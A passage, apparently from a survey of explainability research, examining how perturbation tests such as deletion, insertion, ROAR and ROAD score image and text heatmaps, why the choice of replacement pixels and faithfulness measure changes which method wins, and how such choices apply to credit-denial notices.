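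Their results on film reviews show that this kind of test can disagree with human judgement. LIME scored 0.187 on comprehensiveness, against 0.129 for attention weights, which a network computes as it processes the words, and 0.058 for a random order. But the attention weights agreed better with the passages people had marked, scoring 0.417 on a measure of overlap, against 0.280 for LIME.

Deletion resembles comprehensiveness measured at many cut-offs, and insertion resembles sufficiency. Deletion and insertion measure different properties, so the heatmap method that does best on one may not do best on the other. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), the method that did best on average on a comprehensiveness measure for a large language model did not do best on the matching sufficiency measure.

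### Only the ranking counts

A perturbation test uses a heatmap only to decide the order in which to cover regions. Suppose one heatmap scores the snow 0.98 and the trees and face about 0.01 each, with the trees slightly higher. Another scores the snow 0.34, the trees 0.33 and the face 0.32. Both get the same AOPC because they rank the regions in the same order, but a reader would conclude from the first that only the snow mattered and from the second that all three regions mattered about equally.

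In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) changed the values in a heatmap for a photograph of a bird without changing their order. This produced four pictures, ranging from a broad glow to a narrow spot. All four had identical deletion and insertion scores, because these metrics use only the order in which the heatmap ranks the pixels. This is a serious limitation when judging what a reader will learn from a heatmap, since readers see the colours rather than the ranking.

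To account for the sizes of the scores, Gomez and colleagues proposed measuring the correlation between regions' heatmap scores and the changes in the class score when the program covers or restores those regions. On bird photographs, six heatmap methods for one network had correlations between 0.31 and 0.57 when the program covered regions. When it restored them, the correlations were between −0.12 and −0.04, so the sizes of the heatmap scores were essentially uninformative. Gomez and colleagues caution that these low values don't make the methods bad, because none was designed for this goal. The effect of a region also depends on which others the program has already covered, which could lower the correlation even for a sensible heatmap. Gomez and colleagues also measured how concentrated a heatmap is by dividing its highest score by its average score, but this measure doesn't use the model's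 output.

Turning a heatmap into a ranking of pixels involves choices. *MambaLIFT* (2026) ranks pixels by the absolute size of their scores, so pixels that are strong evidence against a class rank early, along with those that are strong evidence for it. Removing evidence against a class should raise the class score. Ties are another problem. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains bird classifiers with one value for each part of the bird, such as a wing, and spreads that value evenly over the part's pixels, so the explanation doesn't determine which pixel of the wing should go first. The paper notes that pixel-level deletion and insertion reward heatmaps that concentrate on the few most sensitive pixels, which an explanation by parts doesn't try to do.

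### Evidence that comes in duplicate

Suppose there is snow on both sides of the dog, and either patch is enough for the model to answer "wolf". Covering either patch alone leaves the score at 0.90, but covering both lowers it to 0.20. Covering only the face lowers it to 0.85. Occlusion maps are made by covering one region at a time, so here they would show that the face matters and that neither patch of snow does.

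*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes a way to create such cases by constructing two image features that each produce the same output on their own. A fair explanation should give them equal credit. *TempShap* (2026) measured the problem in a forecasting model whose inputs included two equally noisy copies of one signal. Removing one input at a time credited the pair with only about half of their joint value, because the model could still use the other copy when one was missing.

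Region perturbation works better here because it keeps earlier regions covered. If a heatmap ranks both patches of snow above the face, the score stays at 0.90 after the first patch is covered, then falls to 0.20 after the second and to, say, 0.15 after the face, for an AOPC of about 0.36. If it ranks the face first, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.85, stays there after the first patch of snow, and falls to 0.15 after the second, for an AOPC of about 0.21. The snow-first heatmap is better and gets the higher AOPC, but only because the test covered more than one region; after one step, the face-first heatmap would have been ahead.

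This example also shows that there may be no single best ranking. The best single region to cover is the face, but the best two are the patches of snow. According to Møller and colleagues, one ranking can be best at every size only if the best set of each size is contained in the best set of the next size up. They state this condition for the pixels that remain visible. With duplicate evidence, the same condition fails for covered regions.

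Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give opposite results for the left patch of snow. Its comprehensiveness is zero because removing it doesn't lower the classifier's score. Its sufficiency is close to ideal, since the score with only that patch visible might be 0.85. Both results are correct, but using only one would give a misleading picture of the classifier.

### How researchers use the tests in 2026

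Papers on heatmaps continue to use perturbation tests routinely, in many variations. *H-Sets* (2026) still uses the AOPC formula, together with an accuracy-based removal test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to patches of breast MRI scans. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency for language models, removing or keeping the top 10% to 50% of the text on 200 examples from each dataset. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) adapts the test to heatmaps of a classifier's uncertainty. One kind of uncertainty reflects missing evidence, so covering the marked regions should increase it rather than reduce it.

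The more careful studies report several versions of the test. *MambaLIFT* fixed its settings before testing on 1,000 separate images and removed pixels in both directions. It named replacement by the average colour as its main test in advance, then repeated the test with blur. Schinagl and colleagues report class scores and accuracy, predicted and true labels, and both directions of removal, and average the results over three replacement images. They and Møller and colleagues also train heatmap methods to do well on these scores, so high scores for both groups' methods are partly a result of that training.

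Other studies draw strong conclusions from a single comparison. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on 200 images of hand signs. Grad-CAM scored 0.081 on deletion, against 0.211 for a random order, and 0.888 on insertion, against 0.605. The paper presents this as confirmation that the network relies on the marked region as evidence. The gap shows that Grad-CAM's order contains information about the network's response, but an outline of the hand drawn without access to the network might also beat a random order by a wide margin. Adding such an outline to the comparison would show how much of Grad-CAM's success comes from information about the network and how much from finding the hand.

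## How the replacement of pixels affects the result

When a program covers the snow in the husky photograph with a black rectangle, the "wolf" score may fall because the classifier relied on the snow. It may also fall because the training images contained no such rectangles. A classifier's output can be erratic for off-distribution inputs, meaning images unlike those it was trained on. The curve from a perturbation test looks the same whichever caused the drop.

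The second effect can be very large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. New classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information a classifier needs, so lost information can explain only a small part of the first classifier's drop in accuracy.

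### Black squares, noise and blur bring their own cues

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches in a photograph of a flatworm. A ResNet-50 labelled the result "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they covered. Scattered black squares look a bit like a crossword. Across many photographs, blacking out a random half of each image shifted the labels towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The labels changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant patches first, and once a quarter of the image was black, the labels were mostly unrelated to its content.

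The way pixels are replaced can make a perturbation test worthless. Jain and colleagues ranked image patches using four sets of LIME heatmaps: one for the ResNet under test, one for a ResNet of the same design trained from a different random start, one for another type of network, and one generated at random. Covering the top-ranked patches changed the tested ResNet's predicted label about equally often with all four sets.

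Noise and scattered removals have a similar effect. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, points out that removing individual pixels creates fine, sharp patterns, which tend to badly harm a network's performance wherever they are. Blur avoids sharp edges but leaves colours and large shapes in place. A blurred patch of snow is still pale, so a classifier that responds to light backgrounds might hardly react, and an accurate heatmap would then get a poor score.

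A neutral replacement should not lead the classifier to favour any class. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Back to the Baseline* by giving a classifier images made up only of the replacement. For most of the replacements they tried, the classifier still predicted a class with high confidence.

### When the replacement value picks the winner

Some replacements distort the scores of some heatmap methods more than others, so researchers can't rely on the test to rank the methods. A linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, is enough to show why.

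Suppose pixel A has a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2, while pixel B has a brightness of 0.1 and a weight of 0.5. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by its weight times its brightness, which is 0.18 for A and 0.05 for B, so a heatmap should rank A first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 shifts a pixel by 0.5 on average, which changes the score by 0.10 for A and 0.25 for B, so a heatmap should rank B first. The noise raises the score instead of lowering it, so only the sizes of the changes are comparable. The rankings differ for the same classifier because setting a pixel to zero measures what it contributes to the score, while adding noise measures how sensitive the score is to it.

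Picard and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. When pixels are replaced with zero, the methods with the best possible deletion score are occlusion, RISE, gradients multiplied by pixel values, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients over a series of images between a reference image and the photograph. When noise is added instead, the best methods are plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the photograph.

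As with RISE, some of the other winning methods resemble the test. SmoothGrad adds noise to the photograph. Integrated gradients multiplies its result by the difference between the photograph and a reference, which is usually a black image. A pixel that is already black, such as one in a black sheep's wool, therefore gets a score of zero, however much the classifier relies on it. Blacking out that pixel in a deletion test changes nothing, so the test can't expose the mistake.

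Deep networks are too complicated for such proofs, but Picard and colleagues found the same instability in experiments. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the deleted pixels with noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and other substitutes. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement.

Insertion scores gave a steadier ranking across 11 replacements and 14,000 heatmaps, but that alone is not a reason to prefer them, since a ranking can be stable because every version of the test has the same fault. Insertion accumulates 80% of its score while the picture is still far from anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion favours whichever methods bring the picture close to the training data in the fewest steps.

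They then tested whether replacements removed information and kept the image close to the training data. They measured the first by the fall in the classifier's raw scores and the second by the image's distance from the nearest training example inside the network. No existing replacement did both well. Filling the gap with a realistic image didn't solve the problem either. One reason may be that the most realistic filling for a hole in a snowfield, as in the husky photograph, is more snow, which puts back what was removed. They proposed an artificial image, computed separately for each network, that produces values of zero in the network's second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off but didn't remove it.

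### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough repair, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". If a classifier behaves strangely because it has never seen damaged images, they reasoned, it should be trained on them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
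3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times to even out chance differences.
4. Measure the accuracy of the new networks on the altered test images.

A good heatmap method should remove what a classifier needs, so lower accuracy is better. The researchers added two controls that don't use the classifier at all: a random order, and a Sobel filter, which simply marks edges in the picture. These are the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

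| How pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 63.53% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% |
| Gradients | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41% |

Three well-known methods did worse than chance, although they had appeared to work without retraining because accuracy fell steeply. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than anything else. Both start from heatmaps of 15 noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares and VarGrad takes their variance. The results were similar on food and bird photographs.

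The poor results came partly from how Hooker and colleagues turned heatmaps into rankings. They ranked pixels by signed values, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient came last even though the score was very sensitive to it. When they squared the values first, which removes the sign, all three methods did slightly better than random. The poor results therefore don't necessarily mean that gradients contain no information about the classifier. Squaring alone doesn't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared succeeded, though, and they left that question open.

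### The retrained network is a different network

The main objection to ROAR is that it never tests the classifier whose heatmaps it judges. If it were applied to the wolves and huskies, an accurate heatmap would mark the snow, so the program would remove the snow from every photograph, and the new network would learn to use muzzles and ears instead. Its accuracy would stay high, and the accurate heatmap would get a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, whereas AOPC measures one particular model. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) extends the objection to all these tests, since each changes either the images or the model.

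Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the model changes and that redundant features are a problem. They argued that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network. They also argued that testing at several levels of removal would reveal redundancy, because accuracy would drop suddenly once the last copy of a redundant feature was removed.

Their demonstration on artificial data shows that the two questions can have very different answers. They created 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and ranked those four last, which they regarded as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the other twelve. With retraining, it held steady until they began removing the four informative features. They took this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features also contained a shared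 source of noise, and a linear model can use the twelve to estimate that noise and subtract it from the four. In that case the original model did depend on the twelve, as the test without retraining indicated. ROAR correctly showed that a new model could stay accurate without them.

The shape of the removed area can also affect the result. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a heatmap traces the outline of a bird and the program fills that outline with grey, the retrained network can learn to recognise birds by the grey shape.

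Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, which record only which pixels a heatmap would remove. For one heatmap method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

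They also described the leak mathematically. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, and let I stand for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. Then:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third offsets the second, but only if the mask is hard to reconstruct from the altered image. When every removed pixel has the same colour, a small network can reconstruct the mask almost without error, so the third term is close to zero and offsets almost none of the information leaked by the mask.

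The leak keeps accuracy high, which lowers a heatmap method's score when the most relevant pixels are removed first and raises it when the least relevant are removed first. Consistent with this, Rong and colleagues found that when they replaced pixels with the average colour, a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients was the worst of four related methods in the most-relevant-first test and the best in the other.

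### Filling pixels from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues' fix, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes it hard to detect which pixels were removed. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to spot the averaging.

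Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods with each version of the test and compared the rankings by rank correlation. With a fixed colour and retraining, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also hardly affected the rankings any more. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, up from 0.15. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. This means ROAD tests the original classifier, which answers the main objection to ROAR. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (July 2026) runs ROAD in both directions alongside a test that uses the average colour.

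Filling in missing pixels from their neighbours restores scattered pixels better than solid regions. In CIFAR-10, the values of adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.89, so the neighbours of a single missing pixel nearly restore it. The middle of a large hole has no intact pixels nearby to restore it from. A method that marks compact regions will therefore remove more information than one that marks the same number of scattered pixels, whether or not it is more faithful.

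In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that the arrangement of the removed pixels greatly affects ROAR's results. They removed half the pixels in a set of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed random single pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle. Neither choice used any information about the model, but ROAR would rate the rectangle as a much better explanation.

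They then blurred the heatmaps of real methods and controls. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the classifier, because the blur uses only the heatmap. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since averaging noisy values can bring a ranking closer to the truth without adding information. That explanation doesn't apply to the random rectangle, so at least ROAR does favour compact shapes.

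### Training once on random damage

A classifier can be trained to handle missing pixels without learning the shapes of particular heatmaps. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet with a random half of the patches blacked out, and its labels then changed much less as they removed patches. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune one copy of the classifier on randomly masked inputs and use it to evaluate every heatmap method. During the test, they remove only a random part of the region the heatmap marks, and never a larger share of the image than was masked in fine-tuning.

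Because the random masks don't depend on any heatmap, they can't leak the class as ROAR's masks do, and one round of training serves for all methods. Zheng and colleagues checked the test by degrading heatmap methods by known amounts. On images, text and time series, *F-Fidelity* recovered the correct order better than earlier tests did. This is good evidence that it can detect added randomness, but rival heatmap methods usually differ in other ways. The fine-tuned copy also isn't the original classifier, though it should be closer to it than a network trained from scratch.

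### Painting in a plausible alternative

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the highlighted patches as the classifier's second most probable class. For the husky photograph labelled "wolf", that class might be "husky". The heatmap gets credit only if the classifier's label changes to that class, so a switch to "jigsaw puzzle" earns none. It gets more credit if a new heatmap for the second class highlights the repainted area or places that the heatmap for that class highlighted before the repainting.

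Cohen and colleagues judged each test by how far it separated real heatmap methods from random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a VGG network, the gap was 0.18 for deleting pixels, 0.10 for replacing them with the average colour, 0.42 for blurring them and 0.55 for repainting them. On a transformer, blur and the average colour did about as well as repainting. The top-ranked heatmap method also depended on the test. For the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad came first with deletion, blur and average colour, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, came first with repainting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad did well on the older tests because its marks are scattered all over the image, so replacing those pixels causes the most disruption.

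Repainting brings a new risk because the generator adds evidence as well as removing it. It could paint a husky into the snow, which might change the label even if the snow played no part in the original answer. Cohen and colleagues repaint at most 50% of the image because beyond that the generator often just adds another object, but it may also add one when repainting a smaller area. The test is slow and works only for classes that the generator can draw well enough for the classifier to recognise. For ResNet and VGG, these were 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

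### Leaving patches out of the computation

Convolutional networks need a value for every pixel, but a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set. A program can leave out some patches, or block attention to them, without choosing replacement values. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer usually gave the same label even when they dropped large parts of the image, and that when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old. Training the transformer on images with missing patches made little difference, which suggests that it could already handle such images. LIME heatmaps made for that transformer clearly beat random ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise shows images that a transformer still classifies correctly without some patches, while a ResNet-50 gives plausible but wrong labels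 to the masked versions.

The choice can decide whether a study finds anything at all. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the study of breast MRI scans, compared attention masking with three fixed fillings on 116 test cases. A transformer sorted the scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. These are the deletion scores for a random order and three of the six class-specific heatmaps, where lower is better:

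| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black filling, all six heatmaps scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so none stood out from the random order. When the same heatmaps were tested with attention masking, the best two beat the random order by 0.176. Black patches lowered the transformer's confidence so quickly, wherever they were, that their order hardly mattered.

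The researchers blame fixed fillings in general, but their results suggest that the problem depends on which value is used. Their "black" was ten standard deviations below the average brightness, darker than anything in the test scans. Filling with the darkest value in each scan gave a gap of 0.153, nearly as large as the gap from attention masking. White was as far above the average as black was below it and still gave a gap of 0.077, so extremeness isn't the whole explanation. For a convolutional network, which can't use attention masking, a value from the image's own range might be a reasonable substitute, at least in scans with dark backgrounds.

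The classifier was right in only 57% of cases. The researchers argue, correctly, that a heatmap should reflect a poor model as faithfully as a good one, but they acknowledge that the ranking of methods may not carry over to stronger models. Because the study covers only one task and one transformer, it is better evidence that the replacement of pixels affects the result than that Grad-CAM is the best method.

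It also shows that a comparison can be unfair for reasons unrelated to the filling. Grad-CAM produces a separate heatmap for each class, whereas maps of a transformer's attention weights are the same for every class. The researchers made class-agnostic versions of the gradient-based methods by averaging their heatmaps over the three classes. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, and gradient attention rollout's worsened to 0.409, while plain attention from the last layer scored 0.407. Much of the gradient-based methods' advantage thus came from knowing which class to explain. The averaging may also have damaged Grad-CAM in other ways, because it used absolute gradients instead of discarding negative values as usual.

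### What a perturbation test can still establish

A perturbation test reliably measures how a model responds to one kind of alteration in one order. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) interprets its scores only as faithfulness under its own protocol, because every way of altering images introduces its own bias. A test with black bars can directly show how a classifier will react to black bars on a camera lens, but conclusions about the evidence in the original photograph need more support.

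A random order is a weak control because it scatters pixels, while most heatmaps mark regions. Two studies use better ones. Grabska-Barwińska compares each heatmap with heatmaps that the same method produced for other images. These have similar shapes and textures but mark the wrong places, so if the correct heatmap does better, its location must be the reason. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* covers a random selection of the pixels that Grad-CAM ranks highest. The covered pixels are scattered, as in a random order, but stay within the marked region. Neither control would distinguish a faithful heatmap from a neat outline of the object.

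Results are also more credible when different replacements agree, because black squares, blur and missing patches are unlikely to mislead a classifier in the same way. In the MRI study, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the top two methods with all four replacements, although their lead with black was negligible. That supports ranking both above the other methods for that model, but not ranking either above the other, since their order changed with the replacement. *FRInGe* (2026), which measures insertion and deletion against a blurred copy of the image, would need similar results with other replacements to support a general claim about its heatmaps.

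*DECAF* (You, 2026) tries to separate the lasting part of a model's response from the part that depends on the test procedure. The method gradually reveals two versions of an image that differ in one respect, such as the background, from the same uninformative start. If the model's outputs for the two complete images differ, any earlier difference in the same direction counts as evidence. If the final outputs are practically equal, any earlier difference counts as fragility. Changing only the way the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. The evidence barely changed, while fragility grew more than fourfold. Fragility can have causes other than strange inputs, such as a model that is close to undecided, but anyone who measured only the total would have mistaken nearly all of that increase for a stronger effect of the background.

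## Why model-based scores disagree and what optimising them does

Changing the replacement value can change which heatmap method scores best on a perturbation test. So can changing the measure of faithfulness, even with the same replacement value. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, studied this problem with statistics that psychologists use to check their tests. They couldn't establish whether a measure was valid, meaning that it captures faithfulness, because they had no true heatmaps for comparison. They instead checked whether it was reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, because an unreliable measure can't be valid.

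### How far the measures agree

Tomsett and colleagues trained one network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and computed heatmaps for all 10,000 test images with four methods. They added an edge detector as a control, as Hooker and colleagues did. Two of their measures were versions of AOPC. One started with the highest-ranked pixels and the other with the lowest-ranked, and both stopped after at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels. The third replaced one pixel at a time and computed the correlation between the pixels' heatmap scores and the resulting falls in the class score.

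They first checked whether each measure ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37.

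A measure with a low alpha is a poor guide to whether one particular heatmap is faithful. A low alpha doesn't prove that the measure is noisy, since one method may really work better on frogs and another on trucks. Averages over all 10,000 images were precise, but they conflicted too. Gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, scored best when the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, with the average colour as the replacement. It scored worst when the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first, and the edge detector was then among the best.

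The edge detector's success must be an artefact, because it doesn't use the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that it did well because it gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing them with the average colour destroys little information. They also found correlations of only 0.00 to 0.34 between AOPC and the single-pixel measure across the four heatmap methods. They studied one network and presented their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not an estimate of how often it does.

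In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) applied 14 measures to nine heatmap methods and three dummy maps: random noise, an edge detector and a fixed blob in the middle of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with one. For each pair of measures, they compared the rankings of the 12 methods using Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. They regarded two measures as potentially redundant if τ was above 0.9, meaning that both put at least 95% of the pairs of methods in the same order.

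Some measures of other properties passed that threshold. Two measures of how concise a heatmap is had a τ between 0.94 and 1.0, and two of its stability under small changes to the image had a τ between 0.88 and 1.0. But no two of the six faithfulness measures correlated significantly on all the networks and datasets. None of the six consistently ranked all three dummy maps near the bottom either. Pixel flipping, for example, ranked random noise well with ResNet-50, probably because scattered damage to an image worsens a network's predictions wherever it falls.

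The replacement value affected some measures far more than others. Rankings from pixel flipping with different replacement values sometimes correlated with one another at a τ below 0.2, while a version that removed whole patches stayed above 0.85. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) also found low correlations between most measures, but generally high correlations between different implementations of the same measure. It judged removal from the top and removal from the bottom to be largely redundant, which contradicts Tomsett and colleagues. The studies agree that different measures often give different results, but they conflict over how much the details of a single measure matter.

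*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. It tested 13 heatmap methods with 17 measures on models that read documents. It found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness measures, but singled out two, monotonicity and infidelity, as unreliable. It compared all the methods on the same units, whole words and image patches, and tested replacement values on randomly damaged documents beforehand. These steps may explain some of the agreement, but so may the many differences between documents and photographs.

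Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to use several measures and report where they disagree. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell an engineer which heatmap to trust when the measures conflict.

### Three choices behind every measure

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement would remain even if every measurement were perfect, because the measures test different claims. They write each measure as a combination of three choices:

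Faithfulness = A [ ℓ(ω) ], for comparisons ω drawn from ν

The first choice, ν, is which altered inputs to compare with the original. The second, ℓ, is an assessment rule that determines which response by the model counts in the heatmap's favour. The third, A, is an aggregation rule that combines the assessments into one number. They recast eight existing measures in this form, including these six:

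| Measure | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random alterations of a chosen kind | The change in class score matches the heatmap's prediction | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Sets with higher heatmap scores cause larger falls | Correlation |
| AOPC | Growing sets of top-ranked regions replaced | The class score falls | Mean |
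| Comprehensiveness | Marked features removed | The class score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only marked features kept | The class score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Growing sets of top-ranked pixels restored | The class score is high | Mean |

The form covers only tests of a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR, which trains a new one.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, differs from AOPC and insertion because it uses the sizes of the heatmap scores as well as their order:

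Infidelity = average over I of ( Σ φᵢ Iᵢ − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

Here x is the image, s is the class score, I is a random alteration subtracted from the image, and φᵢ is the heatmap score of pixel or region i. The sum is the heatmap's predicted fall in the class score, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better.

### Two heatmaps in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, in at least one case, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They use a made-up model with four features to prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are rank-non-equivalent. The table below uses their numbers, divided by 20, and names the features after parts of the husky photograph. The "wolf" score for the whole photograph is 1.00.

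| Region | Fall when covered alone | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Face | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Left snow | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Right snow | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

If infidelity is computed by covering one region at a time, the predicted fall is that region's heatmap score. Heatmap A's scores match the actual falls exactly, so its infidelity is 0. Heatmap B's is (0.50² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10²) / 4 = 0.07, so A scores better.

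Comprehensiveness gives the opposite result. Heatmap A's top two regions are the trees and the face, and covering both lowers the score by 0.70. Heatmap B's top two are the patches of snow, and covering both lowers it by 0.95, so B is better by this measure. Covering one patch of snow has little effect while the other is visible, but the classifier depends heavily on at least one of them being visible.

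The results differ because of the choice of comparisons, not because of measurement error. Heatmap A correctly describes what happens when one region disappears, and heatmap B correctly identifies the pair of regions whose loss does more damage. If infidelity also included the case in which both patches of snow are covered, A would predict a fall of 0.15 and B a fall of 0.35, while the actual fall is 0.95. Averaged over all five cases, both heatmaps would have an infidelity of 0.128.

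One such case is enough for rank non-equivalence, so the proof doesn't show how often measures conflict on real photographs. The correlations Tomsett and Stassin found suggest that conflicts are common, but they also reflect noise and strange responses to damaged images.

Shanklin and colleagues reject two other explanations for the disagreement among the eight measures they studied. One is that researchers have rival concepts of faithfulness, but all eight measures judge a heatmap by the model's scores, which suggests a shared concept. The other is that the measures estimate the same quantity with different errors, but each defines a different quantity, so better measurement wouldn't remove the disagreement. They think "faithful" is an incomplete requirement because a heatmap doesn't show what its colours mean. The colours could stand for dependence, for sufficiency or for an exact fall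 in the class score.

The argument against rival concepts of faithfulness is somewhat circular, because the framework admits only assessments based on the model's output scores and so excludes any measure based on the network's internals. The paper acknowledges that faithfulness could be defined by the model's internal computation, and it limits its conclusion to the kinds of measure it examined. It also leaves open whether a replacement value is part of the claim or only a way to test it.

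### What a credit-denial notice should name

To show how a real use can settle some of these choices, Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. The law prescribes no method for selecting the principal reasons for a rejection. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve and divides the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history. It calculates each factor's share by switching the factors from the reference's values to the applicant's in every possible order and averaging that factor's effect on the score. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

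Shanklin and colleagues ask what could justify each choice in this method, and distinguish three kinds of reason:

- Explanatory reasons come from the question that the explanation answers. A notice explains why the lender denied the loan rather than approved it, so the reference should be an applicant who would have been approved.
- Institutional reasons come from the rules. One example in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.
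- Normative reasons come from the purposes of the notice, which include helping applicants improve their applications and correct errors.

All three favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but the researchers' illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor. An applicant compared with that profile might learn how they differ from an excellent borrower instead of what they needed to qualify.

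The reasons don't settle how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5 points. The method splits the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice listing the top two factors names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had a wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

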